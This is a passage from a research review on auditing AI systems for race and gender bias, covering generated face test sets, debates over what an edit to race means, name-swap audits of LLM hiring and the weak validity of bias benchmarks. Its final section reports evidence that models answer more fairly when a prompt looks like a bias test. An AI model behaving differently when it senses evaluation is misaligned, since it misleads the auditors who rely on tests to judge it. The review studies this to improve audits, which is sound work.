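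Most of the other figures agree too closely for two separate sets of pictures, which should vary more by chance. In 76 of the 100 cases, the two results are within 0.01 of a point of each other, including all 20 for Llama 3.2. The paper doesn't explain the matches. The models may have relied on the group names in the answer options rather than on the pictures. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the generated people resemble real ones.

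Where the results differed, models tended to show more bias on generated images. Excluding the apparent misprint, the gap between the most and least chosen groups differed in six of the ten combinations of model and activity, and in all six it was wider on generated images. In VLBiasBench, 33 of the 34 gaps were also larger on generated images. Generators may be exaggerating the features that mark a group, as they did in edited X-rays, though the plainer photographs could explain the VLBiasBench result.

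Both checks cover only race and gender. VLBiasBench also tests for bias related to disability, religion and several other attributes, and VIGNETTE covers 75 activities, so most of what these benchmarks measure has not been checked against photographs.

### A direct test

In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues listed generated test sets for specific biases, with proof that they work on actual recognition models, as a task for future research. Liang and colleagues have built the generated half of such a test for face verification, with error rates by group for three models. A full test would run many models on both kinds of data and calculate, for each model,

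discrepancy = group gap on generated images − group gap on photographs

Each gap needs a sign, positive if group 1 has more errors and negative if group 2 does, so that a reversal counts as a failure. If the discrepancy between the generated and real gaps is close to zero for every model, the generated set reproduces the real gaps. If it is, say, 3 points for every model, the generator probably makes one group harder to recognise, and an auditor could subtract the 3 points. If it varies widely between models, no simple correction will work.

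The models should have gaps of very different sizes. The researchers could ensure this by training some of them on data with few pictures of one group. If all the models had similar gaps, a generated set could appear to reproduce them even if it couldn't be used to distinguish a fair system from an unfair one.

The photographs and generated images should also have the same mix of other features, such as hair length, age and lighting. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared generated faces with parliamentary portraits that had a different mix of these features, so the different results are not by themselves a sign that the generator failed.

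A second collection of photographs would show how much results normally vary between real datasets. Even which group has worse results can vary, as it did for skin tone in person detection between FHIBE and FACET. For face verification, the researchers should set each system's threshold once, on photographs, and use it for both photographs and generated images. Otherwise, lookalikes in the generated set would shift the threshold and change the error rates for every group.

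Such a test has to be large. If the error rate is about 5% and each dataset has 1,000 independent test cases per group, the margin of error on one model's discrepancy is about ±2.7 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a false gap of 1 or 2 points. With 10,000 cases per group, the margin falls to about ±0.9 points.

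## What an edited face can say about race and gender

Even if a generated test set reproduced the group gaps from photographs exactly, an auditor could still misread her results. Suppose she darkens the skin in applicants' portraits and a hiring tool's scores stay the same. She has learned something about how the tool treats skin tone, but whether she has learned anything about racial discrimination is a question of construct validity that depends partly on what race is.

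### Constructs and what stands in for them

A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers measure it through something observable, such as income, and this choice of measure is called the operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, and that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between the two.

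One example is software that chose US patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest needs, but it predicted their costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Even software that predicted costs perfectly could therefore have picked the wrong people. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

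Auditors who compare paired faces are usually trying to measure racial or gender discrimination, and they do it with the flip rate, which is how often a model's decision changes after a particular edit. The edit can cover only part of race or gender, as when an auditor changes skin tone but not facial features or hair. It can also change other things. For example, one generator added earrings when it turned men into women.

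Calling the earrings an artifact assumes a view of what gender includes. Few people would say that a footballer's sport is part of the player's race, though one generator changed both together. Earrings, makeup and long hair are harder to classify, because people recognise women partly by them. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They want researchers to debate those ideas openly instead of settling them implicitly by choosing a formula, and the same advice applies to race and gender.

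### The objection that race is not a separate trait

Courts have sometimes described discrimination using the same comparison as a paired test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in the online publication Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup and a shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper. Experiments with matched testers work on a similar principle. Kohler-Hausmann denies that the two versions of the person differ only in race. This objection is separate from the claim that nobody can change a person's race.

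Her argument starts from the requirement that an experiment change the cause being studied and leave everything else as it was. But most social scientists see race as a social position that slavery, segregation and immigration law created, rather than a bodily trait like height. Skin colour is one of the signs by which people recognise it. Race affects a person's schooling and housing, and it also affects how other people interpret what they learn about that person. Two CVs can list the same high school diploma, but an employer who knows that the city neglected its Black schools may value the diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Listing a mostly white school or an integrated one instead would not avoid the problem, because the employer would interpret that in the light of race too.

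Kohler-Hausmann argues that stripping out all these associations, so that the employer reacts to skin colour alone, would remove what makes the reaction racial discrimination. Turning away people with freckles is irrational and unkind, but no body of law has developed around it. Turning away Black applicants is a different kind of wrong because of what being Black means in the society where it happens.

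In another of her examples, a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for a job wearing identical skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. If the employer rejects the man, whether that is discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear. Some of the photographs that Chen and colleagues edited are similar. They put a woman's face on a man's body and clothes, and the same suit may mean something different on a woman.

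### Effects and parts

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) puts the objection in terms of causal diagrams. A cause is separate from its effect and comes first, as when a rock breaks a window. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so they are not its causes in this sense. Similarly, going to Sunday mass is part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of it, so Catholicism itself would change if everyone stopped going. Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that a researcher can change one link without changing how the others work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that this assumption fails for sex and race.

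Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments; it arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The usual causal analysis holds the choice of department fixed and finds no direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that society's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in that setting, so holding department choice fixed leaves out part of what the analysis is meant to study.

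This is a convincing objection to the conclusion that Berkeley had no problem, but a weaker one to the calculation, which still shows whether departments treated their female and male applicants alike. Similarly, an auditor who keeps hair and makeup fixed in an edited face answers a narrower question than whether the system discriminates against women.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add two arguments. The first is that a counterfactual such as "if Nora had not been Latina" presupposes a theory of race, and they consider three such theories. Sceptics believe races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists believe race is real but inseparable from a history of power. Race is easy to switch only under the old biological theory, which treats it as a set of physical traits and is scientifically outdated.

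Even if race is a social construct, it makes sense to ask how someone would have reacted to a different sign of race. Money is a social construct too, and we can still ask whether a shopkeeper would have accepted a different banknote. A constructivist can ask such questions about race without believing that race consists only of such signs.

Their second argument is harder to answer. Philosophers often evaluate a counterfactual by imagining the possible world most similar to ours in which the "if" part is true. But "most similar" is vague. A non-Latina Nora might keep the real Nora's address and school, or she might have the ones Nora would probably have had if she weren't Latina, and the two versions could get different decisions. An auditor who uses an image editor may not make this choice herself. If she types "make this person white", the result depends on which features occurred together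 in the editor's training images.

### The reply from perception

Some statisticians had earlier doubted whether race could be treated as a cause, because nobody can assign it in an experiment and it comes before almost everything else in a person's life. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the perception of race instead of race itself. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, not the applicant. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that a natural starting point is the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's life before then counts as background, which a researcher can hold fixed.

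Counterfactual testing works better on software than on people. Reading one version of an application can affect how an employer judges the other, so researchers compare averages across many employers. A classifier that keeps no memory between runs can process both versions of a portrait under the same conditions, so the auditor can observe both outcomes directly.

The approach also assumes that it doesn't matter what produces the perception. This is doubtful for faces, because skin color, facial features and hairstyle can each change how viewers classify a person, and a system may respond differently to each. Kohler-Hausmann prefers the term "signaled race" because a researcher controls the signal, not what someone perceives.

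Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the reply altogether, because people disagree about what race is and so have no single perception of it that an edit could vary. But an auditor can at least find out what people perceive. If 95% of raters see the edited face as white, she has changed perceived race for those raters, whatever they think race is.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) raises a more serious difficulty by asking what perceiving someone's race includes. Studies have found that distinctively Black names also prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. A researcher who wants the full effect of perceived race has to let these beliefs vary if they are part of perceiving someone as Black, and hold them fixed if they are separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that many researchers hold them fixed because they believe people with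 equal records deserve equal treatment. That may be a good reason, but researchers should defend it as a view about justice.

### A hairstyle as a test case

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood. Researchers cannot change the whole bundle, but they can change one element and measure the effect.

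An invented example shows how the two replies differ. Two hiring tools score applicants from 0 to 100 on the basis of a portrait. Of the Black applicants, 40% wear locs, and none of the white applicants do. An auditor edits faces and hair separately and gets these scores:

| Portrait | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Black face, no locs | 70 | 70 |
| Black face, locs | 50 | 50 |
| White face, no locs | 70 | 70 |
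| White face, locs | 50 | 68 |

On the unedited portraits, both tools give Black applicants an average score of 62 and white applicants an average of 70, a gap of 8 points. If the auditor edits only the Black applicants' faces, tool A's scores don't change, but tool B's rise by 18 points for everyone with locs, or 7.2 points on average across all the Black applicants.

According to the reply that appeals to perception, tool B responds to perceived race and tool A does not. This holds only if viewers see the edited person as white despite the locs. If many still see a Black person, the edit has not fully changed perceived race, and the zero for tool A is weak evidence that the tool does not respond to it.

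If race is a "bundle of sticks" made up of many elements, hairstyle is one of them, and the 20-point penalty for locs in tool A is an effect of that element. This description is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what the tool responds to. It also allows a test among Black applicants alone, comparing each person with and without locs.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor treats each stick as having the same effect whatever else is in the bundle. Tool B illustrates her point, since locs lower a Black applicant's score by 20 points and a white applicant's by 2. But the auditor found this by editing both features in every combination, so her objection is a reason to vary features together rather than to stop varying them. This becomes impractical with many features, because ten with two settings each would require 1,024 versions of every portrait. To choose a few, the auditor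 needs to know which features matter socially, which is the kind of knowledge Kohler-Hausmann says every experiment needs.

Real models can behave like tool B. The models Fraser and Kiritchenko tested associated an orange prison jumpsuit with crime when a Black man wore it but not when a white woman did. This result supports Kohler-Hausmann's claim that race and gender change the meaning of other features, and it shows that a paired test can detect such a change.

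The test cannot settle whether tool A discriminates by race. The tool treats everyone with locs alike, but in practice it penalises only Black applicants. People who agree on every score in the table can still disagree about whether penalising a hairstyle worn mostly by one group amounts to penalising that group. Kohler-Hausmann gives a real example of such a disagreement from the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian-American man who was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission would have a chance of over 36% if Harvard treated him as white and over 95% if it treated him as African-American. Someone could accept those figures and still deny that they show wrongful discrimination.

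She does not want researchers to give up paired experiments. In her view, they can provide good evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same treatment. The evidence depends on that shared judgment, not on isolating "race alone".

Her objection matters less for simple visual tasks. If a face detector fails on dark skin, the darkness of the image may be the whole cause, and an edit to skin tone tests this directly. The history of race explains why the failure is unjust, but the picture doesn't have to reproduce that history. When a model is used for hiring or to describe people, the social meaning of race can affect its output, so an auditor should report "no effect of this change in skin tone" rather than "no effect of race". Under Kasirzadeh and Smart's checklist, the auditor would also explain which view of race she adopted,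 whom she consulted about it, and why she kept the other features fixed.

### False diversity in a face recognition test

Diversity is also a construct, and equal numbers of faces with each label are a poor measure of it. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) describe test data that one of them built for an evaluation of face recognition. Vendors often advertise accuracy of 97% or more, but they tend to measure it on good photographs, while police may search with a blurred frame from a security camera.

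The first test set imitated a police line-up, using celebrity photographs from the web collected in CASIA-WebFace. For each chosen person, the evaluators assembled a line-up of similar faces, then gradually degraded the person's photograph and counted how often the software still picked the right face. Whitney and Norman warn that the effects of choosing particular photographs carry over into the altered versions, and that the alterations may affect some groups more than others.

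The second set consisted of computer-generated faces from the company Synthesis AI. When the evaluator asked for random variation in race, the software returned mostly white men and women. The set had equal numbers of men and women and looked varied at first glance, but the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

Whitney and Norman call the danger "diversity-washing", meaning that a dataset appears to answer criticism about representation but does so only superficially. They also cite Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which has 100,000 faces derived from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans show Black men, and several other groups have fewer. If Microsoft used every scan equally often, the set contains about 5,900 pictures of Black men, but all of them are variations on 30 faces. An error rate from those pictures would look precise but could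 still be far from the rate for Black men in general. New hairstyles and clothes would not solve this, and someone also has to decide who gets which.

Whitney and Norman report no error rates by group, so their case shows how a test set can become unbalanced but doesn't measure how much the imbalance would distort an audit. Their advice to inspect the contents of a generated set as well as its totals is still sound.

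Their second warning is that generated data can make it impossible to trace a model back to people who did not properly consent, even though the generator itself learned from real people's photographs or scans. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete deceptively collected data and the models trained on them, which requires this kind of tracing. The celebrities in CASIA-WebFace never gave informed consent, and Whitney and Norman describe consent for the scans behind commercial face generators as ambiguous at best.

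This argument applies mainly to training data, because the Commission's remedy is to delete models and an audit does not train one. But an auditor who chooses generated faces to avoid using people's pictures without permission should check how the generator's makers obtained theirs. Whitney and Norman see a better use for the technology, which is that communities could generate data to represent themselves.

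### The labels on real photographs

Collected photographs have these problems too, because someone has to decide which group each person belongs to. According to *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), research on fairness pays comparatively little attention to how people get these labels, although racial classification is embedded in state institutions. A government record, a stranger's impression and a person's own description are three ways of measuring race, and they can put the same person in different groups.

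Kohler-Hausmann describes a court case that involved such labels, in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers. The department's expert needed to know how many of the drivers who broke traffic laws were Hispanic, so he had two observers count, from parked cars, those who looked Hispanic to them. In 2015 the judge excluded the evidence because the observers had followed no standard for deciding who was Hispanic. The judge was right that the count was subjective, but if deputies were choosing whom to stop by appearance, then appearance was the relevant characteristic, and the drivers' own descriptions of themselves would have measured it less well.

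Self-reports can be biased too. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of height on dating websites, in which both women and men exaggerated, but men did so more often and by more. An auditor who used those heights to compare women and men would introduce a different error for each group. Descriptions of race and gender raise a further problem, because no physical measurement can verify them, and when a person's own description differs from a stranger's, neither has to be mistaken.

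The choice between perceived and self-described race can change a result even if every label is accurate. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 10% of the women whom viewers see as Latina and 4% of those whom they see as white. Suppose also that viewers see 30% of self-described Latina women as white, and see all self-described white women as white. The gap is 6 percentage points by perceived race. By self-description, the error rate for Latina women is 8.2% and the gap is 4.2 points. The perceived-race figures show how the system performs on people who look a certain way to others, while the self-described figures show how often it fails women who consider themselves Latina, which an organisation representing them would want to know. Generated faces don't belong to real people who can describe themselves, so an audit that uses only generated faces can produce only the perceived-race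 figures.

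## Text audits with swapped names and more realistic tasks

An auditor can swap a name in a text without a generator, so she avoids the unintended changes that come with editing a face. She can also make the setting more realistic, for example by adding the same description of the employer to both versions. With images, it is very hard to vary the realism of a test while keeping the two versions otherwise identical.

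### What a name signals

The two versions differ only in the name, but a name can convey several things at once. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of CV screening by language models, cites research by Gaddis on this problem. Within a racial group, people perceive the names that highly educated mothers often give their children as less strongly racial than the names that less educated mothers often give. An auditor who picks the most distinctively Black names may therefore also be picking names that suggest a poorer background. Names can also hint at a person's region, when their family immigrated, and their age. Mildred sounds older than Madison, for example, because first names go in and out of fashion.

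Language models pick up some of these signals. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that models inferred the intended race from its test names almost perfectly, and that the social class they inferred varied with race.

Suppose a model ignores race but takes 2 points off for any name that sounds working-class. If 60% of the Black names on an auditor's list and 30% of the White names sound that way, the Black names will score 0.6 points lower on average. This gap comes from class, and a longer list with the same imbalance won't remove it.

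One way to check whether a name's effect comes from the attribute it signals is to state that attribute outright. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with JEV, a model that returns decisions without writing text. Compared with the White equivalent, a Black name raised a CV's score by 0.24 points out of 100, and a line saying the candidate was Black raised it by 0.20. An Asian name lowered the score by 0.11 points, but stating Asian ethnicity made almost no difference. The Asian names may therefore have lowered scores for some reason other than ethnicity, though all these effects are tiny.

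A model may link a surname to an elite university, but such links do not reliably predict its decisions (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026).

### Adding company details to a hiring prompt

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the race and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still worked in a fuller prompt. They changed the names on real IT CVs and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

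With the simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about 2% or less in the four open models. When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap rose from 2% to 11% in one of them, Mistral Small. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9%. The largest differences across the experiments were about 12%, averaged over four anti-bias instructions. Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

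Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed it. They didn't rule out the anti-bias instructions as a cause, which were in every prompt. A model told to avoid discrimination may overcorrect, and testing whether this happened would require a realistic prompt without such an instruction.

The results also don't show that more realistic prompts always produce more bias. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared even with Meta's details in the prompt. It came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. For that test they used an older version of Claude, because the newer one rejected nearly everybody. The safer conclusion is that a model can pass with one prompt and fail with another, and it's hard to predict which.

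Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Removing names may not be enough either. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly White, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige as well as race, but the researchers also had evidence from changing the models' internal calculations.

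A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for inputs about Black and White people and took the difference as a "race direction", u. They then moved every v to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where u has length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in all the open models, including the gaps between colleges, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points on a general knowledge test. It suggests that the college affected the decision through the same internal signal as a name. But if that signal includes class as well as race, the experiment still can't separate the two.

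### Models compared with human employers

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) closely follows the field experiment on large US employers by Kline and colleagues. Gao, Jiang and Yan took 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each (24,024 pairs). The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen language models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. To test for gender bias, the researchers also varied whether the name was a man's or a woman's.

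The table compares the employers with five of the models. The figures are gaps in percentage points, and a positive number means an advantage for White or men's names.

| Who screened the candidates | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Employers in the field experiment | +2.1 | No significant gap |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
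| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It treated the two candidates alike in the other 94% of pairs. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the employers' gap, which the researchers put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Without that adjustment, the employers' gap is 2.1 points, nearly the same as GPT-3.5's.

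None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku doing so by as much as 5.8 points.

The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it, though they didn't test the effect of training. The results for newer models are consistent across eight companies, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model tested, so the study can't establish whether other models of its time favoured White names.

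Human employers also differ from one another, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation between companies in the field experiment was 1.9 points for the racial gap and 2.7 points for the gender gap. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, according to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*. An applicant at a disadvantage at one company may therefore be favoured at another. If many companies used the same model in the same way, the applicant would face the same preference at all of them.

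The postings were real, but the prompts gave only the company, job title, location and date, followed by a short structured profile. Karvonen and Marks provided more context and found larger gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested, favoured Black names by 0.4 points in this study and by at least 6% in theirs when the prompt included Meta's details. The company details may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different CVs and only Karvonen and Marks instructed the models not to discriminate.

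### Name effects in CV summaries

Recruiters may also ask a model to summarise a CV and then make the decision themselves. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries. They built 1,073 CVs from standard US descriptions of occupations, matched them with real job postings, and gave each CV names from eight groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names for women and men). Every summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The team ran every version twice to measure how much summaries varied when the input stayed the same.

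The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and neither did the average length and tone of the summaries. But in the three open models, changing the name caused large shifts in the wording of the fourth sentence more often than a second run with the same name did. GPT-4o-mini showed little of this effect. In one example, Llama's summary of an applicant for chief executive mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase suggests that the applicant has already managed staff.

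The team then had two models rate the applicants from 1 to 10. They calculated how often two versions of an applicant would fall on different sides of a pass mark of 6. If k of the eight versions pass, that share is

k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

because eight versions form 28 pairs. These are the average flip rates when Gemma wrote the summaries:

| What the rating model saw | GPT-4o-mini rating | Gemma rating |
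|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Ratings of the original CVs differed consistently between groups. Ratings of the assessment sentence alone showed almost no group differences but flipped more often. Comparing groups would not reveal these flips, as with the smile detector whose flips cancel out.

Nghiem and colleagues emphasise the assessment sentence, but a recruiter would normally see the whole summary. With the whole summary, one rating model's flip rate was higher than with the original CV and the other's was lower, so summarising did not clearly make decisions less stable. The rates also include changes that would have happened without a new name. When a name swap produced an unusually large shift in the fourth sentence, a second run with the same name also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases. The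 team sensibly suggests running each CV twice and sending the unstable ones to a person, which requires no information about race or gender.

They also argue that their synthetic CVs probably give a conservative lower bound on bias in real hiring. Real CVs differ in writing style and other details that can correlate with race or gender, so a model has more to react to than a name. This is plausible for the total gap between groups, but it doesn't make the measured name effect a lower bound. A real CV may also contain more evidence about the applicant, which could make the name matter less. In their own data, large shifts were usually less common for longer CVs and for CVs that matched the job well. The extra signals could also work against the name effect, for example if a model favoured Black names but penalised a writing style more common among Black applicants.

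Ul Haq and colleagues put names on 572 real CVs and tested two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither model showed a statistically significant average effect on scores or ranks, whether the CV signalled the group by name or stated it. The largest average difference in score was about a third of a point out of 100. These results do not suggest that name effects are larger on real CVs. However, the rest of each CV stayed the same, so the test did not measure the effect of differences in style.

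Chance mattered much more. When the researchers ran the same CVs again, an average of 30% of the top-five candidates changed with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. When they changed one candidate's demographic details at a time, 25% to 50% of the original top five dropped out with Luna and 4% to 15% with Sol. The researchers treat these figures as similar to ordinary variation, but a rerun gave every candidate a new score, while the demographic test rescored one candidate and left the competitors' scores fixed.

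Another recent experiment found no clear name effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names.

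### Do contrived benchmarks predict bias in realistic writing?

Many developers test for bias with short artificial questions instead of CVs. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether these questions, which they call "trick tests", identify the models that are least biased in ordinary writing.

One of these used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model had to say whom "he" referred to, then do the same with "she" in its place. The other gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next.

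For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The team used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female, and collected 30 or 64 texts for each combination of model, task and occupation. They counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman, and calculated three scores:

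- Stereotyping is the average of (share of texts that fit the occupation's stereotype − share that go against it).
- Neutrality is the average of |share about men − share about women|, so 0 is the best score.
- Skew is the average of (share about men − share about women).

The scores measure different things. If a model always makes engineers men and nurses women, and writes about both equally often, its skew is 0 but its stereotyping and neutrality scores are both 1, the worst possible.

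The seven models were three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three artificial measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three scores for each of three tasks). Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The team reports a similar lack of agreement between the artificial measures and the realistic tasks for Flan-PaLM.

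This is good evidence that the artificial tests are not reliable guides, but not enough to show that they have no predictive value. A test that picked the right model half the time would still be right in two or fewer of nine comparisons about 9% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. The team also tested only gender and occupation, and wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of taking them from users. The three realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so even a realistic test of bedtime stories might not predict bias in language exercises.

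A larger study of newer models is consistent with this finding, though it did not repeat the experiment. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure bias often ranked the models very differently. The ranking from a benchmark's gender questions was closer to the ranking from its own race questions than to the ranking from another benchmark's gender questions. This suggests that the rankings depend more on how a test is built than on which group it is about. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

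The team also examined BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is often the only bias test in a commercial model's release documents. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests, so a better score may only mean that a model is more capable.

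Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between the benchmarks does not prove they are badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. They compared the benchmarks with each other, not with realistic writing, so they can't tell from this study which benchmark, if any, predicts harm. But benchmarks that rank models differently cannot all be good predictors of the same harm.

### Small changes to the question

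Some of the disagreement comes from details unrelated to fairness. Tang, Truong and colleagues (*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ and another benchmark. They presented the answer choices in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the explanation. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

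The format explained a median of 55% and 61% of the variation in BBQ's two bias scores. The team calculated these figures separately for each model and category of question, so the only other source of variation was the difference between repeated runs. With 22 formats and five runs each, a format with no real effect would still appear to explain about 19% of the variation by chance. Format clearly matters more than rerunning the test, but the percentages don't show that it matters more than the choice of model.

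The changes in the conclusions are more worrying. On questions about sexual orientation, one of GLM 4.7 Flash's bias scores ranged from −0.145 to +0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is fairest. The same model could therefore look moderately biased or almost perfectly fair. Some models also moved from near the top of the rankings to near the bottom. The team reports ratios of up to 57 between the highest and lowest scores, but these are large mainly because the divisors are close to zero.

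### Measuring behaviour in conversations and decisions

Tang and colleagues propose measuring how models behave in conversation. They put two copies of a model in a discussion of a benchmark question and tell one copy that it is, for example, a Black physician. When the two disagree, they record how often one adopts the other's view:

shift rate = P(new answer = the other's previous answer | their previous answers differed)

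The team compares shift rates between identities, so a model that rarely changes its answers does not count as biased for that reason alone. In 8 million conversations with eight open models, some models changed their answers less often when assigned a Black, older or female identity than a White, young or male one. Six such differences were significant on all three benchmarks the team used, mostly in models from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families. With GLM 4.7 Flash, the copy without an identity changed its answer more often when the other copy was identified as Black rather than White.

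The agreement across benchmarks is encouraging. But the team used a single question format for all the conversations, so they haven't shown that their measure avoids the instability they found in BBQ. They argue that the format's effect cancels out when they compare two identities, but this is true only if the format affects both equally. The conversations are also an unusual use of a model. A copy of the model that plays a stubborn Black physician may reveal a stereotype about how such a person talks without showing how the model would treat one.

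*AgentFairBench*, by Morla and colleagues, tests decisions about people instead. A model reads a job application, a loan application or a patient's details, then makes a decision and gives a score. Each case appears with six kinds of name. The model may have to decide at once, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or indicate whether it needs more information.

The team first corrected their own mistake. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same case. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias. But even if the names have no effect, the range of six random numbers is normally larger than the difference between two. For scores that follow a bell curve, it is 2.25 times as large on average.

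After the correction, they found a small effect in hiring. In four combinations of model and instructions, the groups' scores differed consistently, by 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, and White men's names scored lowest. Gao and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in the newer models they studied. The team tested only four models, three of them from one company, and does not generalise to other systems. The "agents" also take no actions beyond a single response for each decision, and a request for more information gets no reply. The benchmark is closer to real decisions than BBQ is, but it can't show whether bias builds up when a system carries out a task in several steps.

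### Whether models recognise a bias test

A model might give fairer answers when a prompt looks like an artificial test than it would in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for signs of this in six open models. They described people by physical features, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronouns the models favoured. Some prompts were plain sentences to continue. Others included an instruction, the words "gendered pronoun", or both, which made them look more like a bias test.

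Prompts that looked more like tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the results changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

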